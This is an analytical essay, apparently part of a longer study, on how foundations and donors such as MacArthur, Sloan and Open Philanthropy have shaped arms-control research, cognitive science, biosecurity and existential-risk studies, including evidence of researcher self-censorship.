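In their own summary, *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas describe three ways funders affect research, which correspond closely to control, anticipation and selection. Outright censorship was rare, though one analyst said a project had ended after a major funder intervened. Most of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves, and several feared that bold proposals, especially for disarmament, would scare funders away. But Egeland and Pelopidas thought the most important influence was the funders' choice of whom and what to support. One interviewee said that a funder who controls the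 questions does not "need to provide the answers as well".

The interviews with grant managers are unusual, because donors seldom admit to wanting influence. A manager at a company that helps to build nuclear weapon systems said that its grants were good for its "brand" and might make a think tank hesitate before criticising the company. The manager was not very interested in the research and would have gone elsewhere for serious analysis.

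The study cannot show how much the money changed what think tanks published, though interviews may be the best way to find self-censorship. Most of the think tanks do not disclose the size of the donations they receive, and for some this money is only a small part of the budget. All 45 accepted it, so there was no comparison group. Defence companies might also fund a think tank because its staff already believe in deterrence. The people who agreed to talk about self-censorship may have been those who worried about it most.

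The study is also about companies and governments, which have weapons to sell or defend, so it does not show that charitable foundations have the same effect. Egeland and Pelopidas accept that analysts funded by companies or governments can do good work, and that close contact with governments may sometimes help, but they worry about which views prosper across the profession. Their programme refuses money from both the nuclear industry and antinuclear activists, and the European Research Council paid for the study.

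Foundations can also steer research, as MacArthur did in 2015. Judith Reppy and the political scientist Catherine Kelleher had been running a project on how the world might eliminate nuclear weapons, at first with a Carnegie grant. They organised a course and edited a book. When they applied to MacArthur for money to continue, its staff told them to change the subject from nuclear disarmament to "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers", and they did. The new question was how countries could keep the peace with small arsenals, which assumes they keep some weapons.

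MacArthur did not tell Reppy and Kelleher what to conclude, and its staff may have thought the narrower question was more useful. Schelling, whom many in the field admired, had argued in 2009 that a world without nuclear weapons might be less safe. The request is still odd, because in the same year the foundation adopted the goal of eliminating the material that weapons are made from. It evidently preferred to pursue that goal without paying anyone to study abolition directly. The report's title doesn't show that they had first proposed something else, and a reader who saw only the published work could easily think the question was their own.

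Seven years later MacArthur decided that deterrence needed questioning. It used some of its last grants to create a research network to do this, and chose Harvard's Managing the Atom project to run it. MacArthur had given that project more than $20 million since 1987, mostly for research that took deterrence for granted. The evaluators reported in 2024 that the network had brought in a wider range of people but that deterrence theory had not fundamentally changed, though two years was a short time for new research. If MacArthur had funded research that questioned deterrence in 1987, it might have had more scholars outside Harvard to choose from.

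### Arms control on the four tests

Whether arms control passes the funding test depends on how strictly one reads it. Ford and MacArthur, which built most of the field, now contribute little or nothing, but other private donors with a purpose have taken their place. The largest of these, Carnegie, has made nuclear grants since 1983. Arms control has remained more dependent on a few foundations than any other field discussed so far. Professors are in a stronger position because universities pay many of them, and the Belfer Center has its second endowment.

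The field has a poor record of setting its own agenda, though Adams improved it for a time by spreading grants among many people and disciplines. MacArthur later made it worse by concentrating on one goal. In 2015 its staff could replace one research question with another because there were few other funders to take the proposal to.

Arms-control scholars have often published findings that their government disliked, on bombing in Indochina and on missile defence. They have less often contradicted the foundations, which mostly agreed with them on these issues. Scholars who question deterrence itself have mainly worked at the edge of the field or, like Egeland and Pelopidas, with other funding. The clearest evidence against a foundation's plan came from evaluators hired by MacArthur, which then stopped funding the field. MacArthur used the evaluation properly, but its decision gives grantees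 little reason to tell the next donor that a strategy is failing.

The university centres at Harvard, Cornell and Stanford are all still open under new names, more than fifty years after Ford's first grants. Independent groups such as the Arms Control Association are more exposed when funders leave, because they have no university behind them. They have now been through the departures of Ford, W. Alton Jones, Hewlett and MacArthur. Ford, W. Alton Jones and MacArthur are on record as leaving at least partly because governments had not changed their policies, over which researchers have little influence. The Wilson Center gives the same reason for Hewlett's departure.

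## Two Sloan programmes with an end date: cognitive science and biosecurity

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation routinely leaves the fields it funds, whereas Ford and MacArthur left arms control after they had lost interest or hope. Miller (2003), in *The cognitive revolution*, describes Sloan's support for neuroscience as highly successful, but the foundation moved on to something new when that programme ended in the mid-1970s. It now lists 20 completed programmes, on subjects including marine life, outsourcing and working past retirement age.

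One reason the Sloan Foundation ends programmes is that it could not afford to keep funding them all. It spent nearly $75 million on online learning between 1992 and 2009 and $44.1 million on biosecurity between 2000 and 2010, or about $4.4 million a year on each. At that rate, continuing all 20 of its completed programmes would cost $88 million a year, more than the roughly $80 million in annual commitments listed in its *Grants Database*.

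Sloan does not fund endowments, so a field it leaves needs other income fairly soon. The foundation credits its programmes in biosecurity and synthetic biology with a "sustainable approach" to a new subject. It seems to mean that governments, universities or other donors will pay for whatever proves useful. Researchers who know when funding will end can at least plan for it. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, advised in 1978 that Sloan's temporary money would suit three-year fellowships for young scientists without other commitments. He also recommended endowed professorships, which he admitted were "not very exciting to a foundation".

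### How Sloan named cognitive science

Cognitive science combines several disciplines, including psychology, linguistics and computer science, to study the mind. Foundations had supported parts of it long before Sloan did. According to *What was/is “Cognitive Science” (CS)?*, the Josiah Macy Foundation paid for conferences between 1946 and 1953 where mathematicians, engineers and social scientists discussed how machines and living things control themselves. In 1960 the Carnegie Corporation funded a Center for Cognitive Studies at Harvard, where McGeorge Bundy, then a dean, found it some rooms.

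In the mid-1970s two of Sloan's vice-presidents wanted to follow neuroscience with a programme connecting the brain to the mind. Researchers had several names for this work, and in 1976 the two men chose "cognitive science". Deciding what the name covered took longer. In 1977 George Miller, a psychologist who had helped start the Harvard centre, learned that a Sloan staff member had been talking to people at MIT and might recommend investing in artificial intelligence. Miller argued, "shamelessly" by his own account, that the money would then go on computers. His concern was reasonable, since McCarthy's advice the following year included equipping more departments with computers, at about $200,000 for a medium-sized research group.

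Miller proposed a much wider field of six disciplines, adding neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy to the three above. Sloan liked the idea, partly because the foundation was sensitive to the charge that it had become part of MIT's endowment. Miller, a psychologist with an obvious interest in the outcome, thus largely decided which disciplines belonged to the field that the foundation had named.

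### The report of 1978

Sloan then brought together a committee from these disciplines to describe the state of the field and recommend what to do. The committee met once, in Kansas City. Its members knew their own subjects and had heard of a few interesting findings in the others, but after hours of discussion they became unwilling to judge each other's work. Each member instead summarised their own discipline. Miller and two fellow editors "patched together" the summaries into a report, which they never published.

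The report gave the field a common objective of discovering how the mind represents and processes information and how the brain does this. It also showed the six disciplines as the corners of a hexagon. The editors thought that 11 of the 15 possible pairs of disciplines already had an established area of research, such as psycholinguistics between psychology and linguistics.

If no member could assess another discipline, the committee had no good way to decide which of the 11 connections most deserved money. The disciplines also disagreed about fundamental matters. McCarthy considered meaning more important than grammar, and thought the followers of the linguist Noam Chomsky had done harm by insisting that grammar came first. But he did not want Sloan to settle the argument, because he thought involving funders in scientific controversies wasted time and might not help the best work win.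 He preferred fellowships because they let young scientists "vote with their feet".

A second committee reviewed the report and Sloan accepted it. The foundation gave grants to several universities on condition that they use the money to promote communication between disciplines. Seminars and symposia flourished for several years in the early 1980s, and Miller thinks many scholars became more tolerant of work outside their own subjects. The overview *Cognitive science* lists a "substantial infusion" of Sloan money among the things that gave the field an institutional presence. Miller regretted that Sloan did not follow up the programme.

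Other funders also supported parts of cognitive science. One of Sloan's smaller grants went to Michael Gazzaniga at Cornell's medical school, who used it to start what became cognitive neuroscience. The McDonnell and Pew foundations later put $12 million into it. Pennisi's *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience* reported that more than a dozen universities competed for the first six grants of $1.2 million each. The National Science Foundation was also holding planning workshops on cognitive science by 1991, according to *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science*.

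### "What happened to cognitive science?"

In 2019 Rafael Núñez, of the cognitive science department at the University of California, San Diego, and several colleagues asked whether the six disciplines had ever become one. They distinguished a *multidisciplinary* field, where several disciplines study the same subject side by side, from an *interdisciplinary* one, where they come to share theories and methods. *Where is Cognitive Science Now?* (Rigoli, Goel and colleagues, 2020) describes the method of the 2019 study, which Rigoli co-wrote.

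| What the study examined | What it found |
|---|---|
| Citations in the journal *Cognitive Science*, 2000 to 2018 | Cognitive psychology increasingly dominated |
| Where the journal's authors worked | Most had posts in psychology |
| Training of professors in the four departments that award doctorates in cognitive science | Too many psychologists, and a varying mix of everyone else |
| Degree requirements at all 33 North American institutions offering a bachelor's degree in the subject | No course was compulsory everywhere, and no programme clearly required anthropology |

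Núñez and his colleagues concluded that cognitive science had failed to become a coherent interdisciplinary field. They also thought it was unlikely to become one soon, given how it trained its students.

A journal published eleven commentaries on the study. Few commentators disputed the basic facts, and the argument was mostly about whether those facts counted as failure. Abrahamsen and Bechtel, in *History and core themes*, had similarly found "few if any core characteristics" that all cognitive scientists embraced, beyond an interest in cognition and a habit of crossing disciplines.

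Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, denied that the founders had wanted a single theory. She asked two of them, Donald Norman and Allan Collins, who had set up the field's scholarly society with Roger Schank two years after all three helped to found its journal. Norman replied that he "most definitely did NOT believe" there would ever be one coherent view of cognition, and Collins said he had not thought about the question. But they were recalling their intentions from forty years earlier, and Gentner had sent them the article she disagreed with. Miller, who had edited Sloan's report and wrote before the dispute, recalled an "original dream of a unified science" that still appealed to him, so the founders probably wanted different things.

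Sloan required only that the disciplines talk to each other, a more modest goal than Miller's dream. By that standard, the dominance of psychology is a bigger problem than the lack of a common theory, and here Gentner agreed with Núñez. Psychologists wrote about a quarter of the papers she sampled from the journal's 1978 issues and over half in 2008. Between 2002–2006 and 2015–2019, the share of submissions listing psychology as a field fell from 78 to 70.7 percent, while the share listing artificial intelligence or computer science fell from 25.3 to 11.6 percent. Gentner pointed out that many AI researchers now work in industry, on projects that don't require them to think about how minds work.

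Some of the study's measures probably exaggerated the imbalance. In *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, Bender (2019) described an article in *Cognitive Science* that cited 51 works. More than half were anthropological, but only two had appeared in anthropology journals, so a count based on journals would have missed nearly all of them. Bender also found anthropological ideas or methods in 13 of the 42 special topics in the society's second journal. But that journal's editors deliberately look for neglected subjects, so the topics are better evidence of what the editors wanted than of what most cognitive scientists do.

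Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, objected to how the study had grouped journals by their citations. Its method put each journal on a single branch of a tree, so a journal with equally strong links to psychology and linguistics would have to be placed with one or the other. He also defended the differences between departments, arguing that no department can be good at six disciplines and that one strong in neuroscience can attract students whom a department full of linguists cannot. If every department relied heavily on neuroscience, he added, a large cut in neuroscience funding would damage them all.

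In *Becoming cognitive science*, Goldstone (2019) thought the field still had a coherent subject, namely what minds are, where they come from and how they work. *Missing the Forest for the Trees* accepted that the field had not followed the path its founders expected but called it "alive and well". Núñez and his colleagues replied in *For the Sciences They Are A-Changin'* that their critics had to take the difference between multidisciplinary and interdisciplinary work seriously. They still saw no common curriculum or conceptual core.

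### Sloan's biosecurity programme

Biosecurity is the effort to prevent outbreaks of dangerous disease, whether natural, accidental or deliberate, and to prepare for those that happen. Sloan began funding it in 2000, when the American government had no organised approach to it. The following year, somebody posted anthrax spores to journalists and politicians, killing five people, and biosecurity, which had looked obscure, became a national priority.

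The Sloan Foundation concentrated first on preparedness. It helped pay for Ready.gov, the government's public advice on emergencies, and a similar campaign in New York. It also supported bioterrorism training for police forces through Interpol, and funded what is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, then the Center for Biosecurity at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. Other grants dealt with the risk that scientists' own methods and materials might help someone make a weapon. The best known of these paid for a National Academies report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. Sloan was nearly alone in funding this work, though the MacArthur Foundation gave $500,000 between 2007 and 2009 to an international forum on biosecurity and biosafety standards.

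American government funding for biodefence rose by more than 2,000 percent between 2000 and 2010, and Sloan gives its programme much of the credit. The anthrax attacks are a more obvious explanation, although officials with sudden new money to spend may well have turned to people and ideas that Sloan had already funded. Outsiders have done little to test the foundation's account. Gigi Kwik Gronvall, a scholar at the Center for Health Security, wrote the book-length history of the programme, and its subtitle praises Sloan's "leadership in biosecurity".

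Sloan ended its biosecurity programme in 2010. Three years later, two researchers from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, interviewed Paula Olsiewski of Sloan about the programme. *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski* (Berger and Rosenberg, 2013) summarises the discussion, which covered pandemics and laboratory accidents as well as terrorism, and the lack of any estimate of how likely a bioterrorist attack was. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of GiveWell. Alexander Berger later became its chief executive, and it went on to fund the Center for Health Security, as Sloan had.

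### Filippa Lentzos's objection

Open Philanthropy was mainly interested in *global catastrophic biological risks*, such as an engineered pandemic that could do lasting damage to civilisation as a whole. It spent heavily on work on these risks as part of a wider concern with existential risk. In 2019 Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this money might permanently change how people in the field thought.

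Lentzos argued that biosecurity covers a range of dangers, from natural outbreaks and careless laboratories to state weapons programmes. She considered a global catastrophe among the least likely, but thought work on it was absorbing much of the field's experienced staff. Open Philanthropy's grants were large and went to a few carefully chosen groups. She was also uneasy that a private body had become powerful in international policy before scholars had examined its effects. Sloan had already put private money into work at Interpol and the World Health Organization, but Open Philanthropy had a narrower purpose.

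Her objection rests partly on arguments from her earlier articles that building or improving a dangerous virus is hard even for experts, and that terrorists have shown little interest in germs as weapons of mass destruction. She thought that Bill Gates and other public figures who talked about bioterrorists drew attention away from governments.

The main reply is that an unlikely event can still deserve the most attention if it would be bad enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outbreak killing 1,000 people has a 1 in 10 chance each year, which gives 100 expected deaths a year. A catastrophe that killed 500 million people would add 5,000 expected deaths a year if its annual chance were 1 in 100,000, but only 5 if its chance were 1 in 100 million. Both chances fit Lentzos's phrase "extremely unlikely", but they lead to opposite conclusions about where the money should go, and nobody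 has data that could show which is closer to the truth. Someone who also counts the future generations lost in an extinction would give priority to preventing it even at much smaller chances.

An adviser to philanthropists made other points in Open Philanthropy's defence. He argued that every funder steers research, including governments, which tend to think only as far as the next election. Open Philanthropy's grants did not have to displace other work, he said, and its critics could have asked it to fund a wider range of subjects as well. He also thought it odd to call researchers highly intelligent and then assume that money alone had changed their minds, when the arguments might have convinced them. These points are fair, but they don't fully answer Lentzos. Experienced biosecurity researchers were scarce, and one who spent three years on engineered pandemics was not studying laboratory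 accidents in that time.

Some informal evidence of researchers' views comes from a person who had talked to several of them. They were reportedly glad of a major new funder but wary of the sudden change in what was easy to get funded. Some established researchers had moved to catastrophic risks and accepted that these mattered, but did not want them to crowd out everything else. The same person would not repeat the conversations in detail in public, because people needed to feel free to speak. The person also suspected that Lentzos had partly wanted to show that criticising Open Philanthropy was safe. That people wondered whether it was safe suggests they were already anticipating Open Philanthropy's reaction, even if it would have welcomed the criticism.

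Biosecurity also has a difficulty that demography and area studies did not. A detailed account of how to cause a pandemic could help someone do it, so careful people keep some of their reasoning private. A critic within effective altruism, the movement many of these researchers came from, complained that Open Philanthropy's staff were especially cautious about this and too busy to explain their thinking one to one. Newcomers therefore tended to adopt the funder's priorities without being able to check them. The caution is sensible, but a funder's mistakes are likely to last longer when few people can see the reasoning behind them.

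### Who pays for biosecurity now

By February 2026, Open Philanthropy had given more than $90 million to the groups covered in Longterm Wiki's *Biosecurity Organizations*, a largely machine-written reference page. That is over twice Sloan's total spending, without adjusting for inflation. The page calls Open Philanthropy the dominant funder of biosecurity work connected with effective altruism, but it covers only organisations of that kind. Governments fund far more biosecurity work overall, through vaccine development, disease monitoring and military research.

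Even the scale of private funding is uncertain. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* argued that effective altruists underestimate how many other funders there are, but it also found surprisingly little philanthropy for catastrophic risks, new protective technology or campaigns for better rules. That is hard to reconcile with Lentzos's description of a field with abundant money of this kind. The two accounts may describe different groups of people. A few million dollars makes little difference to a national vaccine programme, but it can employ a large share of the specialists who write about biosecurity policy.

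### After the deadline

Open Philanthropy began funding biosecurity several years after Sloan's last grants, and by then the American government had become a much larger funder than either foundation. The Center for Health Security comes closer than the field as a whole to having passed from one founding donor to another, because two foundations with different aims have each been important to it. Cognitive science has no comparable patron. Universities took on its courses and professors, and a department that teaches undergraduates every year has a reason to exist regardless of foundations' interests.

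The two fields also differ in who has influenced their questions. Psychologists came to dominate cognitive science without a donor's help, mainly through their numbers, and when Sloan left, the field lost one of the few funders that paid for the different disciplines to take part. In biosecurity, the worry is that a single funder's priorities shape the research. Sloan paid for work ranging from household emergency advice to laboratory rules, whereas a specialist who wanted Open Philanthropy's support had good reason to write about catastrophes.

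Núñez and his colleagues worked in one of the four departments they studied when they published their criticism, and the field's society gave both critics and defenders space in its own journal. None of them had much to fear from Sloan, which had stopped funding the field more than thirty years earlier. Sloan had also never committed itself strongly to a particular theory of the mind, so cognitive scientists could not easily embarrass it. Biosecurity's founders, however, had to defend their argument that the danger of a biological attack justified much more effort. Lentzos disputed an important part of that argument, the threat from terrorists, but the evidence is too limited for either side to prove the other wrong.

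Both fields outlived Sloan's programmes, but it is hard to attribute their survival to the end date. Cognitive science already had a journal and was about to have a society when the grants began. The anthrax attacks brought biosecurity a wealthy successor funder that no foundation could have arranged.

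## Existential-risk studies: a field with a few large donors

The donors who founded demography and arms-control studies have mostly died, lost interest or left the funding to others, while the largest donors to existential-risk studies are still giving. Unusually, the field's early research also came before its large donors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the papers that first defined existential risk in 2002 and 2003, more than a decade before Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made its first large grants on the subject. In demography, Edward Scripps and the Milbank trustees worried about population before there were many demographers to fund. If existential-risk researchers and their donors now agree, it is probably partly because the researchers persuaded the donors.

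Beard and Torres's *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* divides the field's short history into three waves. The first was openly transhumanist; its members hoped people would use technology to become more than human. That hope still affects the way many researchers define the dangers they study.

### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005. The money came from James Martin, a writer on computing who had given the university more than £70 million, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Only a small part of this went to the institute. Martin's interests were close to Bostrom's, since he thought this century would make or break humanity, but the Oxford school he had founded also funded research on many other subjects.

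Anders Sandberg, a long-serving researcher at the institute, gives an unusually detailed account of its income in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He reports that Martin's school provided 60 percent of the money between 2005 and 2016, and that the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors provided 20 percent each. The sums he lists come to about £4.2 million, though he seems to leave out research grants from public bodies. In the early years the institute employed only three researchers besides Bostrom. The European Union paid them to study the ethics of human enhancement, but they kept some time for the questions they cared about more. One member complained that without unrestricted money they had to "chase academic funding pots".

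*Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom's bestseller about machines far more capable than people, brought in richer donors. Open Philanthropy gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Together the grants totalled more than three times everything on Sandberg's list for the previous eleven years. Sandberg describes the money as unrestricted and says it let the staff expand as they thought best. According to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions*, Open Philanthropy described its 2018 support a little more narrowly, as funding for work on artificial intelligence, biosecurity and "macrostrategy", the study of how present choices affect the very long run.

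The staff were probably freer under Open Philanthropy than they had been under the European Union, because the donor had chosen an institute that already shared its interests. A researcher there who lost interest in existential risk would have had a harder time than one who switched from studying one catastrophe to another.

The Future of Humanity Institute had about 40 staff just before the pandemic. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring and raising money, and much of the 2018 grant remained unspent. The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames a "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy. He recalls that after both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into the institute's account. The closing statement on the institute's website also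 cites "administrative headwinds". In its own statement, which *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* quotes, Oxford thanked the researchers but gave no reason for the closure. The public record therefore contains the staff's side of the dispute and very little of the faculty's.

Oxford closed the institute even though it had a willing donor and money in the bank, whereas foundations had often worried that universities would let a centre close when its grants ended. The institute's largest team, which worked on how governments and companies should manage AI, had already left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. It became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

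### Cambridge, Chicago and the independent institutes

An administrator from Bostrom's Oxford institute became the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Jaan Tallinn had helped to found. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a paper criticising the field, lists some of the people behind its main institutions. Elon Musk, for example, had given money to the Oxford institute and sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board.

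Musk was also the first large donor to the Future of Life Institute, an American charity co-founded by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He gave it $10 million in 2015, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. The charity passed money on to other researchers, including $1.8 million for people at Bostrom's institute in its first round of grants. In 2021 the charity started a $25 million programme on AI safety with support from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It also campaigns, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

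The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank founded in 2011, is much smaller and has relied on modest private gifts. The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory is newer and mainly trains students. Open Philanthropy supported it in 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy also gave $55 million to establish the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, where the Kennedy Foundation had paid for the university's bioethics institute half a century earlier. Of these institutions, only Bostrom's is known to have closed.

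### How much comes from one donor?

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. There is no reliable figure for Coefficient Giving's share of funding for existential-risk studies in 2026. The best evidence covers only parts of the field, or earlier years.

Campos and Schiff call Open Philanthropy the main grantmaker for work on extreme risks from AI, with $330 million in grants by 2023. Cremer and Kemp added up the grants in its online database in December 2021 and found $196 million for AI, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for other work on global catastrophes, though not all of the AI grants concerned existential risk. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, a secondary compilation, estimates that philanthropists together gave $110 million to $130 million for AI safety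 in 2024.

Open Philanthropy's share of AI funding is hard to calculate from these figures because the result depends too much on dates. Its total for AI rose by $134 million between December 2021 and some point in 2023. If that took two years, it was giving about $67 million a year, or a little over half of the estimated total from all donors in 2024. If it took only one, it was giving slightly more than that entire total. These figures are also of little use for judging the funding of people who study volcanoes or the collapse of civilisations, who may not get AI money at all.

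The funding figures are clearer for single institutions. By July 2022, Bostrom's institute had received more than $20 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another donor in the field, according to EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*. Open Philanthropy had therefore given at least 80 times as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Coefficient Giving also advises other donors, so its influence is larger than its own spending and harder to measure. In an online argument around the end of 2024, a critic estimated that Good Ventures still supplied at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, across all its causes. A member of its AI policy team replied in *lukeprog's quick takes* that this was untrue, particularly for his team. He said the organisation advised more than 20 other philanthropists, who turned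 down most of its recommendations, and that over the past year it had helped to move tens of millions of dollars from donors other than Good Ventures to work on global catastrophic risks. Outsiders cannot easily settle the argument, partly because Open Philanthropy stopped publishing detailed accounts of most grants in 2016, as *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant* explains.

Governments have begun to fund some related work. The European Research Council gave Bostrom's institute €2 million to study decisions under extreme uncertainty, and the British and American governments have set up bodies to test AI systems. A specialist in AI safety may therefore find a government job, but government money for existential risk as a general subject seems scarce.

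### What the grants pay for

Open Philanthropy has used most of the older tools of field-building. In 2017 it gave Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute $1,995,425 in core support (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support*, 2017). It later gave the institute $939,263 for new doctoral places. A "Committee for Effective Altruism Support" examined the application for this second grant. *Effective altruism* is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers.

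Other grants are for younger students. In April 2024 Open Philanthropy gave the University of Chicago $301,800 for a summer research fellowship on reducing existential risks, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2024)*. Two years earlier it gave $509,543 for a similar programme in Cambridge, England. The donor said it wanted projects "growing the community of people motivated to improve the long-term future", according to Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative — Summer Research Program*.

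The Ford Foundation paid students to learn Arabic or Thai without knowing what they would later think of American foreign policy. A summer programme for people already motivated to improve the long-term future selects more strongly for opinion. This is not sinister, since a summer school on malaria also attracts people who want to reduce the disease. But someone who suspects that existential risk gets too much attention probably won't apply, and so won't be in the field ten years later to argue that view.

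### The criticism in "Democratising Risk"

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute and Luke Kemp at the Cambridge centre when they wrote their paper. They thought that studying human extinction was important but that the field's methods were not good enough. They mainly criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. *Total utilitarianism* is the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, so it is good to add happy people to the world. *Strong longtermism* is the view that, in some situations, the best choice is whichever has the best effects on the very distant future.

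Cremer and Kemp argued that these beliefs had become part of the definition of existential risk. Bostrom calls it an existential catastrophe if humanity never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that is physically possible. His definition puts a billion years of peaceful and fair life without much new technology in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord avoids this conclusion by defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He suggests making the world safe first and then thinking carefully about what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp replied that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe before deciding what it is. They proposed studying the risk of extinction, which almost everyone wants to avoid, separately from the question of which futures are good.

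They also objected to multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers of future people, a method that makes the difficulty in the biosecurity dispute much worse. One of the lower estimates they cite is that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. On that estimate, a project that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save ten billion lives on average, more than the number of people alive today. If it cut the chance by one in a trillion, it would save 10,000. The answer depends largely on a researcher's guess about the probability, although the calculation looks objective.

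They also made a more practical complaint, that researchers in the field tended to take one danger at a time and ask whether it could kill everybody. Disaster specialists also ask how exposed and vulnerable people are, and whether the response might make matters worse. Studying each danger separately would miss risks that arise when they combine. For example, some scientists have proposed cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles alone would probably not cause a global catastrophe, but if a war stopped the spraying after several decades, the warming it had prevented would arrive very quickly.

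Cremer and Kemp thought the field neglected the option of not building dangerous technology. Ord, for example, considered AI the largest existential risk of the next century but recommended research on making it safe rather than a delay. Cremer and Kemp pointed out that governments had agreed in the 1970s not to use weather modification as a weapon, and that research on it seemed to have declined. Their criticism has applied less to the field since the Future of Life Institute campaigned for a pause. They also worried about what frightened governments might do. Bostrom had discussed whether a world with very dangerous technology would need constant surveillance of everyone, and an authoritarian ruler could find that idea useful. Cremer and Kemp proposed recruiting researchers with more varied beliefs and putting major recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

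Readers can check most of their claims about definitions against the works they cite. Their evidence that one approach dominated the field is weaker. Two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations in total and a paper offering an alternative had 24, but Bostrom's papers, from 2002 and 2013, had more time to collect citations than the alternative, from 2018. They documented who the donors were and noted that Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had written along similar lines, but they did not show that donations had caused the approach to spread. Bostrom had set out most of it long before Open Philanthropy existed.

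### Fear of the donors, and their replies

Cremer then wrote in a forum post about *Democratising Risk* that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. More than 20 people had reviewed it, and the published text was the 28th version. Many reviewers had argued with it fairly and improved it. But some people, often senior scholars, had tried to stop the two from publishing. They said in private that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cost researchers their funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Others thanked the two but did not want their names connected with the argument.

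The post is good evidence that some researchers were afraid, although it does not show who they were or how many. It is not evidence that a donor had threatened anybody, and Cremer herself wrote, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." She also inferred that the whole field was working under a "chilling effect", which a number of private conversations cannot establish.

Several funders replied in the comments. One, who signed as Will, said he was sorry about her experience and offered to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Another, Nick, wrote that such a paper would not count against anyone in his funding decisions. A third agreed and added that whoever had warned the authors about angry funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of another fund said the fund also wanted to pay for critiques.

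The senior scholars tried to suppress a paper, apparently because they expected donors to dislike it rather than because donors had asked them to. If the donors were being honest, they would have been glad to see it. The donors' assurances probably helped, but they were easy to give, and a rejected applicant can't check whether the donors held something against them.

Some commenters thought the hostility had a simpler cause. One called the paper "poorly argued" because it covered too much and often asserted its points instead of defending them. This commenter also noted that it did not mention how hard it is to give future generations a vote. Others saw no great problem with a few specialists having unusual moral views, so long as most of the world's money followed more common ones. That view is reasonable for a small research field, but less so once its members advise governments, as several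 already did.

Cremer and Kemp republished *Democratising Risk* as a chapter in September 2024, in the same book as Beard and Torres's history. The chapter's highlights describe the dominant approach as aligned with the interests of elites who are themselves adding to existential risk (Cremer and Kemp, 2024).

In Open Philanthropy's most detailed public reply to complaints of this kind, lukeprog wrote that people cannot tell from a funding refusal why it was made, and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. He said his team often thought a project was good but better suited to another donor. He added that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental points, including whether AI could cause a global catastrophe.

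The second point is stronger. The first is surely true of many individual decisions, but it does little to reassure people who are already guessing. If one of two possible donors gives an applicant no reason for its decision, she will look for one, and what she said about the donor last year is an obvious candidate.

In the same discussion, it emerged that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that it did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. lukeprog said that his team sent such proposals to other donors, who had millions of dollars available, and that the real shortage was of promising projects. His main critic did not believe this and thought Open Philanthropy's choices had kept it from meeting the right people. Both could be right, because a group that had heard it was unwelcome might never have applied.

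### Outside studies of AI safety

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) identified four main methods people use to build the field of AI safety, which overlaps heavily with existential-risk studies. These are careers advice and online forums, forecasting, research papers, and competitions with prizes. Little besides the research papers would have been familiar to the Ford Foundation. With a prize, a donor can set the question and get dozens of people working on it, while paying only the winners.

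According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), the study also found that people in AI safety rely heavily on trust and reputation, and that a fairly small group has a great deal of influence over policy. Ahmed and her colleagues also saw a risk that everyone would come to think alike. A young researcher in a university department who annoys the leading figures can still publish in a journal whose referees have never met her, but she has fewer alternatives in a field where a good reputation among a few hundred people largely substitutes for a publication record.

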